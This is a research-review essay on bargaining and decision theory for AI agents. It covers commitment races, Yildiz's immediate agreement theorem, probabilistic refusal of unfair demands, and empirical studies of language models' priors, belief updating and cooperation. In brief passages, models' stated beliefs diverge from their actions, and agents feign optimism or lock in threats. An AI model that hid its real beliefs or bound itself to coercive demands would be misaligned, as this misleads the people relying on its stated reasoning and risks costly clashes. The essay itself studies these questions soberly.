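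The effect of training may also depend on the method. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, lists updateful decision-making among the weaknesses that even a very capable system could acquire through design or training. A 2021 result by Bell and colleagues suggests that one common kind of training favors it. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the result shows that value-based learners, which learn how much each action is worth, can converge only on ratifiable policies. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if the agent could not improve on any of its actions at the moment of acting. The agent could improve on paying after heads, and on daring when the opponent has already dared. A system that learned this way and regularly met crazy opponents therefore could not settle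 on always daring.

Developers often train language models differently, by sampling a group of responses and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) tested how this affects a model's views on decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because one's choice has no effect on the copy's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because one's choice is evidence of what the copy will choose.

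In the experiment, the model Kimi K2.6 was told that it was playing against a copy of itself, and each response was graded by how well its choice did against the other responses in a group of 16. If half the group cooperates, the cooperators average −0.07 and the defectors average 1.07, so training reinforces defection and the reasoning behind it. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and 2 changed the other way.

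Before the training, most of Kimi's support for non-causal theories went to updateless decision theory and the closely related functional decision theory, so the experiment shows that training in games can move a model away from updateless views. But the setting was very simple and was chosen to make the effect easy to see. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train their main models in this exact game, and that other training might easily reverse the effect.

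In the same study, two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Functional decision theory also judges whole policies, but endorsing it in the abstract is different from sticking to a losing demand because an earlier belief recommended it.

Other recent tests mostly concern whether models treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, while GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. An agent that updates could behave either way, so these results don't show whether any of the models is updateless.

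Newcomb's problem is not much more informative about whether an agent updates. You can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) reports that seven leading models all said they would take only the closed box. When the prize in that box fell to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both, which the essay treats as a sign that they had not been reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes is then worth about $1,010 on average and taking one is worth about $991, so an updateless agent should switch too. In the original problem, an updateful agent that follows evidential decision theory would also take one box, because it chooses before it sees what is inside.

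The benchmark used in the Kimi study has a similar limitation. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which another model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Updateful and updateless versions of evidential decision theory give the same answer on 13 of these questions and clearly differ on only 2.

A more direct test would show a model that its opponent has already committed to a demand, and check whether the model commits to an incompatible one. A model that backs down may get a smaller share, but a mistaken prior can't lead to incompatible commitments as long as the model sees its opponent's commitment in time.

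## The case that agents with different priors can still agree

Negotiators with sharply different beliefs can sometimes agree at once, without either changing its mind. This goes against the idea, which economists have used since at least the 1930s, that optimism causes bargaining delays. If each side expects to do well by waiting, no deal available today may satisfy both.

### The immediate agreement theorem

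In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz (2003) studied two players dividing a dollar. In each round, chance picks one of them to make an offer. If the other refuses, they play another round, in which the dollar is worth only a fraction δ of its previous value. Making the offer is an advantage, because that player can give the other just enough to accept and keep the rest. The players disagree about who is likely to make the offers. These beliefs are common knowledge, so by Aumann's agreement theorem they can't come from a common prior.

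Suppose two players have two rounds to divide a dollar, the discount factor δ is 0.6, and each player is certain of making the second-round offer. Whoever makes that offer can take the whole dollar, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. Each player therefore expects a dollar in the second round, which is worth 0.60 in the first. A first-round deal would have to give each of them at least 0.60, and there is only one dollar, so they wait. The same happens whenever 2δ is greater than 1.

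Now let the game last four rounds, and let the players be just as overconfident. Working backwards from the end gives a different result:

| Round | What each player expects from waiting | Total needed for a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0 | 0 | The player making the offer takes everything |
| **3** | 0.60 | 1.20 | No deal |
| **2** | 0.36 | 0.72 | The player making the offer keeps 0.64 |
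| **1** | 0.384 | 0.768 | The player making the offer keeps 0.616 |

(Each row measures amounts as shares of what the dollar is worth in that round.)

In round 2, both players know that round 3 will fail. Refusing an offer would mean waiting two rounds, when the dollar will be worth only 0.36. The player making the offer can therefore offer 0.36 and keep 0.64. In round 1, each player is sure that they will make the round 2 offer and keep 0.64, but that is worth only 0.384 in round 1. Two shares of 0.384 add up to less than a dollar, so the players agree immediately.

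The general argument uses a measure of the players' optimism, y(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) − 1, where pᵢ(t) is the probability that player i assigns to making the offer in round t. With a common prior, y(t) is 0, because exactly one player makes each offer. If both players are certain that they will make the offer, y(t) is 1. Let Vᵢ(t) be the amount that player i, at the start of round t, expects to get. The sum S(t) = V₁(t) + V₂(t) can be more than the dollar they have to divide.

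A player who refuses an offer in round t expects δVᵢ(t+1). If the players can agree, the one making the offer gives the other exactly that much and keeps the rest. It therefore gets what it would have expected from waiting, plus a prize of 1 − δS(t+1). Each player expects to win this prize with probability pᵢ(t), so

Vᵢ(t) = δVᵢ(t+1) + pᵢ(t) × (1 − δS(t+1))

Adding the two players' equations gives

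S(t) = 1 + y(t) × (1 − δS(t+1))

A higher S(t+1) means a smaller prize in round t. If the players will still be optimistic in the next round, S(t+1) is at least 1, so the prize is at most 1 − δ. Even if both are certain of winning it, S(t) is then at most 2 − δ. A deal in the round before requires δS(t) to be at most 1, and it is, because δS(t) is at most δ(2 − δ), which equals 1 − (1 − δ)² and is never more than 1. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so if the players would agree in one round, they would also agree in all the rounds before it.

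Under Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem, players agree at once if it is common knowledge that they will stay optimistic for long enough. Each still expects to make the next offer, but would have to offer a lot to get a deal, because the other is optimistic too. Optimism can still prevent agreement close to a deadline, but only for a limited number of rounds, at most one when the discount factor δ is 0.6 and six when it is 0.9.

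The effect is large. Suppose there is no deadline, δ is 0.9, and each player is certain that it will make every offer. S is then the same in every round, and the equation gives S = 2/1.9, so each player expects only about 53 cents. Each would expect the whole dollar if its rival shared its belief about who will make the offers.

Yildiz also proved that the players agree immediately if optimism fades gradually, with y never falling by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one round to the next over a long enough period. When δ is 0.9, y can fall by about 11 percentage points a round. A deadline has the same effect as a sudden collapse in optimism, which is why the two-round game fails to produce immediate agreement.

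### What the theorem leaves out

Yildiz named several limits to the result. For agents that could fight, the most serious limit concerns outside options, which a player can take without the other's consent. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and each player is sure that a court would award it 60 cents tomorrow. Each then needs at least 54 cents today, which adds up to $1.08, and extra rounds of bargaining don't help. The rival's optimism can't reduce what a player expects from the court, because the player doesn't need the rival's agreement to go there. Two agents that each expect to win a fight are in the same position.

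The players must also not change their beliefs sharply as they negotiate. If they do, each player has a reason to wait for the other to adopt its view.

Finally, the players' beliefs must be common knowledge. In one of Yildiz's examples, the first player is sure it will make every offer. The second player usually believes this too, but sometimes believes that it will make the next offer itself. With δ at 0.6, a second player with that belief will reject anything less than 0.24. If the first player is 80% sure that its rival doesn't have this belief, it does better by offering nothing than by offering 0.24. If that 80% is accurate, its offer is refused one time in five. Hidden beliefs also give players a reason to feign optimism and build a reputation for it, because a player gets more in equilibrium when others think it is more optimistic.

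The model also has no binding demands. Yildiz's players settle because each can compare an offer with what it expects to get by waiting, and the other's optimism makes waiting unattractive. An agent that has bound itself can't act on that comparison. If both players in the four-round game had bound themselves to refuse anything below 0.60, no offer could satisfy them both, even if the game had more rounds.

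They would also have a reason to bind themselves. The player who receives the first offer gets 0.384. If it could have visibly bound itself to refuse anything below 0.60, an unbound rival would have given it 0.60 and kept 0.40 rather than get nothing. Each player might try to bind itself before the other does, which brings back the commitment race.

Even so, knowing each other's beliefs, as agents do in Yildiz's setting, could protect agents that can lock in demands, and may matter more for them than having the same beliefs. In the demand game, two agents both lock in a demand for 6 when each is 90% sure the other will yield. If each also knew that the other was rational and 90% sure, it could work out that the other was about to lock in its demand, and could no longer be 90% sure that the other would yield. The clash therefore requires at least one agent to be ignorant or mistaken about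 what the other believes. Clifton's Threatener also failed because it misjudged the Target's prior.

### Waiting to persuade

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) studies optimistic players who learn as they negotiate. Each player expects events to prove it right and the other player to notice. If the other player's beliefs are easy to change, a player can do better by waiting for this than by agreeing immediately.

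Suppose each player starts as if it had already watched ten offers and made eight of them itself, so each gives itself an 80% chance of making the next one. As they bargain, both count the actual offers and update by Bayes' rule. After t rounds, the measure of optimism y is 6/(10 + t). It starts at 0.6 and shrinks at the same rate whoever makes the offers.

Let δ be 0.99, so that the value shrinks by 1% with each round of waiting. Solving Yildiz's equations for this case shows that the players refuse every offer in the first eleven rounds and agree in the twelfth, after losing about 10% of the value. Both know from the beginning when they will settle, but they disagree about the terms because each expects to have made most of the offers by then.

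The players settle while they still disagree about who is likely to make the offers, because they have started to learn more slowly and it is no longer worth waiting for the other to change its mind. In the twelfth round, y is still about 0.29, and their optimism would take more than 580 rounds to become too small ever to cause a delay. If each had started as if it remembered making 80 out of 100 offers, they would have been just as optimistic at first but much slower to learn, and would have agreed immediately.

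Learning can therefore delay agreement even though it brings the agents' beliefs closer together. Two agents known never to revise their beliefs might settle sooner than two fast learners, provided neither had committed to a demand. Yildiz proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the agents are patient enough, although the share of the value they lose becomes very small.

### More than two parties

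The immediate agreement theorem doesn't fully extend to larger groups. *Waiting to settle* (Ali, 2006) gives a counterexample in which three players have five rounds to divide a dollar, and all three must consent to the division. The discount factor δ is 0.57, and each player is certain that they will make every offer themselves.

| Round | What each player expects from waiting | Total needed for a deal | Result |
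|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0 | 0 | The player making the offer takes everything |
| **4** | 0.57 | 1.71 | No deal |
| **3** | 0.32 | 0.97 | The player making the offer keeps 0.35 |
| **2** | 0.20 | 0.60 | The player making the offer keeps 0.60 |
| **1** | 0.34 | 1.03 | No deal |

In round 3, the player making the offer must give the other two so much that it keeps only 0.35. Round 3 is therefore hardly worth waiting for, so the players accept little in round 2, and whoever makes the offer keeps 0.60. This makes round 2 so attractive that all three refuse to settle in round 1, and 43% of the value is lost by the time they agree.

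Yildiz's equation still applies, with y now equal to the sum of all the players' probabilities minus 1. It has a steady solution, where S is the same in every round. If S differs from this value in one round, the difference is δy times as large in the round before, and in the opposite direction. With two players, y can't be more than 1, so the difference shrinks towards zero as we work backwards. δy can exceed 1 when there are three or more players, and the difference then grows as we work backwards until it prevents agreement in some rounds. In a 51-round version of the example, the players would refuse to agree in the first round, agree in the second, and keep alternating until near the end.

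δy exceeds 1 only if the players are so optimistic that their estimates of their own chances of making an offer add up to more than 2, when with a common prior they would add up to 1. Three players who each gave themselves a 60% chance of making each offer would still agree immediately in any sufficiently long game.

When delays do occur, the loss depends on how long a round lasts. With three players who are each 90% sure of making every offer, and a δ of 0.9, Ali calculates a one-round delay that loses 10% of the value. With ten players who are all certain and a δ of 0.12, a one-round delay loses 88%. The loss almost disappears in long games if offers are frequent enough. AI agents that exchange offers in seconds would therefore lose very little from delay, even if they were all very overconfident. But speed wouldn't help agents that had locked in incompatible demands, because their disagreement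 is permanent.

Ali also found that majority rule can waste less than a requirement for unanimous consent when the players are optimistic.

### Whether mutual optimism can explain war

Political scientists have had a related argument about a traditional explanation for war, that each side expects to win. In 2007, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that if rational states share a common prior and either could still choose peace, mutual optimism alone can't lead them to war.

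Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10. A settlement would give each 5. If they fight, each side loses 1 and the winner takes the whole territory. Either side can keep the peace by accepting the settlement, so war happens only if both choose to fight.

If the states have different priors, each can be 80% sure of winning. Each then expects 8 − 1 = 7 from war, so both fight. With a common prior this can't happen, whatever private information they have:

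1. A state's decision to fight makes a difference only when the other state also decides to fight. A rational state therefore chooses war only if it expects at least 5 in those cases.
2. Averaged over everything the first state might know, its expected payoff in the cases where war happens is then at least 5. The same is true of the second state.
3. The two averages must add up to at least 10. But the states share a prior, and war always leaves them with a total of 8, so the averages can only add up to 8.

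The two states therefore never both choose war. This is the averaging step behind the no-trade theorem, applied to a war instead of a bet. If a state learns that its enemy is also eager to fight, it should consider what the enemy might know that it doesn't.

Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011 that this conclusion depends on assuming that either side can keep the peace on its own. In the standard models of a crisis, one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the second state has an 80% chance of winning if it is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. The first state knows only that one opponent in four is strong. After subtracting the damage from fighting, a strong opponent expects a payoff of 7 from war and a weak one expects 3.

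The first state could guarantee peace by offering 7, but it would keep only 3. If it offers 3, a weak opponent accepts and leaves it with 7, while a strong one fights and leaves it with an average of 1. Its expected payoff from offering 3 is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5, so it offers 3 and goes to war one time in four. Before each war, the first state estimates its own chance of winning at 50%, while its strong opponent estimates its own at 80%. These estimates add up to 130%, so the two states are optimistic relative to each other even though they share an accurate prior. When the opponent is weak, the estimates add up to only 90% and there is no war.

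Fey and Ramsay's argument doesn't apply to agents with different priors, because it assumes a common prior. Together, the two arguments show the value of a last chance to withdraw. The first state would learn from a refusal that its opponent was strong, and if it could then improve its offer, it might prefer to give up 7. An agent that has locked in its demand can't improve its offer, whether its optimism came from its prior or from private information.

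### Whether advanced agents would find a way to coordinate

Yildiz's players reach agreement under fixed bargaining rules. Yudkowsky claims more broadly that sufficiently rational agents would find ways to avoid destructive clashes, even in games where standard theory predicts them.

Yudkowsky made part of this case in the dispute with Soto over whether updateless agents have reason to avoid information. He argued that such an agent learns a fact and then responds as its earlier self would have wanted. In his view, only a perverse rival, willing to accept a loss to punish the agent for learning, could make ignorance worthwhile.

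Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn anything they like, and said that describing them as scared of information had been something of a caricature. But an agent still has to decide which facts should affect its actions, and that decision depends on its prior. Agents with different priors could therefore adopt policies that clash, and Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on compatible beliefs or ideas of fairness.

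Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races is that an agent should sometimes accept an unfair offer, but not often enough to make unfair offers profitable. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* works through the policy for two players dividing $10, where the fair split is $5 each and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If a rival offers $4 and keeps $6, the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The rival's expected payoff is then slightly less than $5, so it would do better offering a fair split.

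| Rival keeps | Agent accepts slightly less than | Rival's average is just under | Agent's average is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% of the time | $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | $5 | $0.56 |

An agent that refused every unfair offer would also discourage them, but it would get nothing whenever a rival made one anyway. The probabilistic policy wastes much less. The agent can refuse even less often when a clash would be very harmful. In the essay's version of Chicken, each player loses 100 in a crash, a fair arrangement is worth 2, and a player that drives straight gains 5 if the other swerves. Even if an agent swerves 97% of the time, its rival does worse by driving straight, because the rival can expect only 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, compared with 2 from the fair arrangement.

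The policy doesn't require agents to have the same idea of fairness. In the earlier example based on Kokotajlo's warring AIs, one agent wants 6.67 units out of 10, while the other considers 5 each fair. If the second agent accepts the first's terms slightly less than three times in four, the first gains nothing by asking for 6.67 instead of 5, and they usually reach a deal. They still fail about one time in four, which would be unacceptable if failure meant war.

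Readers of the essay raised several practical problems. An agent can't calculate how often to refuse unless it knows what its rival stands to gain. The rival can also exploit repeated offers. If the agent will still accept a fair offer after rejecting an unfair one, the rival can ask for $9, get it about half the time, and settle for $5 otherwise, for an average of about $7. One commenter suggested rejecting the first offer, explaining the policy, and then allowing only one more offer. But this can also prevent the agents from reopening talks for good reasons, such as new information about what the goods are worth.

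Another reader objected that the problem is symmetrical. Both sides want to be known for sticking to their policy whatever the other side does, the target so that nobody threatens it and the threatener so that targets give in. Something else has to explain why the target's policy should win. Cooperation among targets might explain it, though the reader thought other asymmetries might favor threateners.

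### When a rival commits first

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the probabilistic policy doesn't address the central problem of commitment races, which is that agents lack common knowledge when they choose their programs. A rival that knows an agent will refuse often enough has no reason to make an unfair demand. But the rival may have to commit before it knows the agent's policy, and it may reasonably expect a softer one.

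The demand game shows how much this matters. Suppose a rival must decide whether to lock in a demand for 6 before it learns whom it will meet. It believes that a fraction r of other agents always yield and that the rest accept its demand with probability a. Staying flexible would get it 5 against either kind. Locking is worth

6r + 6a(1 − r)

If a is 0.8, the rival expects to gain from locking whenever it believes that more than one in six agents always yield. The policy's suggested acceptance rate of just under 5/6 removes this gain only if the rival believes that almost no agents always yield.

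| Share of agents the rival thinks always yield | Highest acceptance rate that removes the gain from locking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1/6 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| 3/4 | 33% |
| More than 5/6 | None |

To choose a, the agent therefore has to estimate what the rival believed when it made its commitment. If the rival was confident enough that others would yield, no amount of refusing could have deterred it. The agent can still limit its losses by accepting some of the time, but each refusal produces the clash the policy was meant to prevent. Probabilistic refusal reduces the danger from incompatible ideas of fairness but does not remove the danger from mistaken priors.

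The rival may have reason not to wait and look, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* using two AI bargainers called Alice and Bob. Each chooses a program that can make its demands depend on the other's program, so neither has to lock in a rigid demand. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice may expect anyone who looks first to be planning to give way, so she could write her program to demand more from a rival that has looked. Bob could instead choose without looking and have his program lower its demands if they are incompatible with Alice's. Alice could then write hers to demand more from programs that do this. Either precaution makes a clash less likely but may get Bob a worse deal, so he could reasonably prefer to risk a clash.

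Some people hope that Alice and Bob would reason so similarly that each could treat their own choice as settling the other's. If Bob chose a fair demand, he could then count on Alice to do the same. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. Agents may fall into clusters whose members can predict each other but not agents outside the cluster.

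Competition might also favor agents that make fair commitments, since others would treat them better. DiGiovanni accepts this for cases where others see the commitment before making their own. But past success in those cases doesn't give an agent a reason to demand only a fair share when its rival will commit without seeing the agent's commitment.

Yudkowsky has agreed that there is a basic structural problem. He presented probabilistic refusal as an example of what a solution should achieve, without claiming to have a general theory. Kokotajlo is also fairly optimistic, partly because bullying is a poor strategy if many agents have defenses against it, and partly because agents could put off thinking about their rivals until they have worked out safer ways to bargain.

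In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

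## Whether separately trained AI systems start from different beliefs

Clifton gave reasons to expect separately built agents to have different priors, but gave no measurements. Researchers have since begun to measure the beliefs of language models, the networks behind most current AI agents. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the web (pretraining). Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and behave in particular ways (post-training).

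### What a prior means for a trained network

A network begins with random weights, but its architecture and training method make some patterns easier to learn than others. This bias is the closest thing a network has to a prior before any evidence. It doesn't assign a probability to anything a negotiator would care about, such as whether a stranger is stubborn. A trained model does, but those probabilities already reflect its training data.

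The risk of a clash between two negotiating agents depends on the probabilities they hold when the negotiation starts. These probabilities are posteriors relative to the training data, but they serve as priors in the negotiation. Even if they differ only because the agents were trained on different data, they can still cause a clash, because neither agent has seen the other's data.

Researchers can look for these probabilities by asking the model, by inferring them from its choices, or by decoding them from its internal activity. These methods may give different results. Suppose a model, when asked, answers that there is a 30% chance that its opponent will lock in a demand for 6, and then locks in the same demand itself. If it is maximizing its expected payoff, that choice implies a probability below 20%.

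One way to check a model's stated probability is to test whether its decisions add information. If the stated probability that a patient has a disease includes all the model's information about the diagnosis, then also seeing its treatment decision shouldn't improve anyone's prediction of the diagnosis. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that decisions did contain extra information, though not much for the strongest models.

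In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the other answers well, putting pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

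Beliefs and actions match less well when smaller models play games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple decoders to read beliefs about opponents from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the models' own statements in four out of five comparisons. In repeated games, a player that responded optimally to the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the model in about 95% of cases. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents that moved around simple grid worlds. A decoder shows only what information is present, and the model may not use it. Two such models could therefore share a belief about an opponent and still act differently.

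### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

Asking a model for its prior may produce a refusal, or a prior that the model doesn't use. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use on people.

In the earlier example of the curt message, stubborn strangers open curtly 60% of the time and other strangers 20% of the time, and the model's prior probability that a stranger is stubborn is 10%.

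1. The researcher imagines a stubborn stranger and draws an opening message, which is curt with probability 60%.
2. The model sees only the message and guesses the stranger's type, giving each answer as often as its posterior warrants. It guesses "stubborn" 25% of the time after a curt message and about 5% of the time after a polite one.
3. The researcher imagines a new stranger of the type the model guessed, draws another message, and repeats the process.

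The model guesses "stubborn" about 17% of the time when the stranger is stubborn and about 9% of the time otherwise. In the long run, it therefore guesses "stubborn" 10% of the time, which is its prior, regardless of the starting point.

Zhu and Griffiths used the method on GPT-4. For example, they told it a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then picked a random age below its answer and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each. GPT-4's most common predictions for everyday quantities matched those earlier studies had recovered from people, though it did better on the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate. The method also gave a median date of 2042 for superhuman AI.

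All this depends on the model sampling its answers from a posterior, and Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* how the results can mislead if it doesn't. In one of the original tasks, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin tosses and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred. The chains ended up close to all heads or all tails, which would suggest a prior that most coins are completely biased. But a model with no prior could produce the same result by copying the observed share, predicting 70 heads after seeing 7 out of 10. Once a simulated run came up all heads, such a model would predict all heads from then on. Cui and Yu therefore start the chains from different places, since a real prior should emerge from any of them.

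One study tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On the coin task, GPT-4o mini behaved as if it were copying its input, two Claude models settled around one half, and Llama 3.1 leaned towards tails. On life expectancy, all six settled on similar distributions. The test is small, but unusual in comparing recovered priors across developers. The results may mean that models agree where the web contains plenty of data and differ where the facts leave a question open. If so, they may also start from different beliefs about a new kind of opponent.

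*AutoElicit* (2024) describes another approach, which estimates the rule a model uses to make predictions within a prompt and compares it with the model's stated prior.

### Whether language models update by Bayes' rule

Researchers can test how a model updates without knowing whether its prior is reasonable. The curt message should triple the odds of stubbornness whether the model's prior was 10% or 5%. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the changes in models' probabilities with the changes Bayes' rule requires. It tested five families of models that had received no post-training and found that larger and more capable models followed the rule more closely.

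Sobotka and colleagues found that the models' internal beliefs about an opponent changed by about the right amount early in an interaction, but too little later on. By the tenth round of a simple repeated game, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen below half its initial value. An agent that updates this way would give too much weight to its first impressions of an opponent.

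Mistaken first impressions can also lead to evidence that seems to confirm them. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which strategy it thought it was facing and what it planned to do. The belief usually settled before the choice. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong belief about its opponent. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. After repeated defections on both sides, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. It then defected again, although cooperating would have brought cooperation in return.

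Training can improve how language models update their beliefs on evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models learned to infer a user's preferences about flights, and their conclusions did not depend on the order of the evidence. But two models that both update well can still have different priors.

### How similar models are on facts and open-ended questions

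Models from different developers make surprisingly similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer:

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

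Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong answers would tempt anyone. But when more accurate models made mistakes, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Models' mistakes may therefore become more alike as the models improve.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found something similar for open-ended requests with no right answer, such as writing a slogan. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 71% to 82%, and some models used identical phrases.

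Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. Answers that expressed different ideas were still typically about 70% similar. Jiang and colleagues also had not compared the models with people. Very similar pairs were still two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas, so some of the effect remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river.

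These results concern knowledge and style, and models that are similar in those respects may not have the same beliefs about their opponents. For example, two models can make the same mistakes about chemistry and still disagree about which of them will back down.

### What models expect of other agents

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a game that depends on beliefs about other players. Everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should guess 33, a player who expects others to reason that way should guess 22, and so on. If everyone's rationality is common knowledge, everyone guesses 0.

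Each of the 28 models played 50 times against "humans", 50 against "other AI models" and 50 against "AI models like you". Of these models, 21 clearly distinguished between people and AIs, with a median guess of 20 against people and 0 against other AIs. Most of the models, whoever built them, therefore seem to expect other AIs to be highly rational. The evidence is indirect, because 0 is also the textbook answer and a model might recall it when the prompt mentions AIs.

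Even a firm belief that other AIs are rational wouldn't help much in the demand game, where a rational opponent could either lock or yield.

Kim also found that 20 of the 21 models guessed lower on average against AIs "like you" than against other AIs, and concluded that they rank themselves as the most rational, though the difference was only about one point. If models from every developer did expect to outthink the rest, they would be alike in their self-confidence but have different priors, like the two confident copies.

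*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can anticipate one another when they all want to make the same choice. People often manage this by choosing whatever stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. More than 20 models answered 28 multiple-choice questions, trying to give the same answers as one another without communicating. They often did as well as people or better, but did worse on questions that depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

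More reasoning did not help. One model produced elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled, a strategy that would fail if its partner received the list in a different order. Agents in the demand game could use focal points to decide which of them should yield, but only if they notice the same ones. The two teams' turn-taking agents clashed because they relied on different cues.

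The largest differences between developers appear when interests conflict. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination and depth of reasoning, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Three of them show how different their habits are over ten rounds:

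| Model | Cooperates in the first round | Cooperates in the last round | Cooperates after the other cooperates | Cooperates after the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | at least 99% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 0% | 78% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | under 3% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first round is the most informative about priors, because neither player has seen the other act. But actions reflect more than beliefs, since Claude may cooperate either because it expects cooperation or because it values fairness. In the last round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so no belief about the opponent can explain cooperation there. The models must therefore differ in something besides their expectations.

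Affonso also included the Nash demand game, in which both players name a share and get it only if the shares are compatible. When models from different developers met, average demands were between 32% and 51%, and cooperative models did not demand less. Most pairs of averages in that range are compatible, which may mean the models expect others to claim about half. But the averages may include occasional extreme demands, and these players could not commit before the game.

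Other studies also find both similarities and differences. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) matched the behavior of three reasoning models to simple rules for how players form expectations. The models were alike when the other player had a good reputation or none, and slightly less alike when it had a bad one. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated in every round, while Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners.

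### Where the differences come from

Affonso suggests that models learn similar strategic reasoning from shared training text, while post-training gives them different attitudes to cooperation. Changes between model generations fit this idea. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A developer's successive models presumably learn from much of the same web text, so the text alone is unlikely to explain such large changes. But Affonso did not vary post-training alone, and model size may also matter, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

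Which company developed a model seems to matter much less on questions of fact. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one set of questions and 2 on the other. Most of the agreement was between models from different companies. Training on the same web data is a natural explanation, though Jiang and colleagues mention that models may also have learned from text written by other models.

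Even copies of one model can reach different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had each of two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two copies could therefore start a negotiation on opposite sides of the 20% threshold even if they had received the same information.

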